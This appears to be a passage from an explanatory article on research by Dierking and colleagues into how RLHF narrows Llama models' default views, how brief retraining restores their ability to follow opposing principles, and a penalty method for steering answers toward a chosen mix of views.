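Dierking and colleagues then trained the most affected Llama models briefly on the recognition questions alone. Recognition rose from near zero to over 90%, and so did the models' ability to follow either principle when told to. Their default answers stayed mostly on the trained side. Similar wording in the recognition questions and the instructions may explain some of the recovery, but both abilities changed far more than the default answers did.

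Training removed the default because every example favored one side. The ability to follow the other side's principle is more like a forgotten skill, since the training included no instructions to follow a principle. But the penalty also contributed to that loss, because training penalized the answers that the instructions later called for. A short period of practice restored the skill without changing the preference, just as a few steps of retraining restored robots' performance on old tasks.

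Restoring a balanced default takes a different remedy. Dierking and colleagues add a second penalty to RLHF, for moving away from a chosen mix of views. At the optimum, the share of each view is proportional to

p^(1−α) · q^α,

where p is its share under ordinary RLHF, q is its share in the chosen mix, and α rises from 0 to 1 as the penalty gets stronger. If ordinary RLHF would express one view 99% of the time and the developer wants an even split, α = 0.5 gives 91% and α = 0.9 gives 61%. The penalty changes how often each view appears but leaves the relative probabilities of answers within a view as RLHF would set them. In early tests on a Llama model, the method moved answers on one cultural difference closer to the chosen mix while the reward pushed answers on another toward one side.
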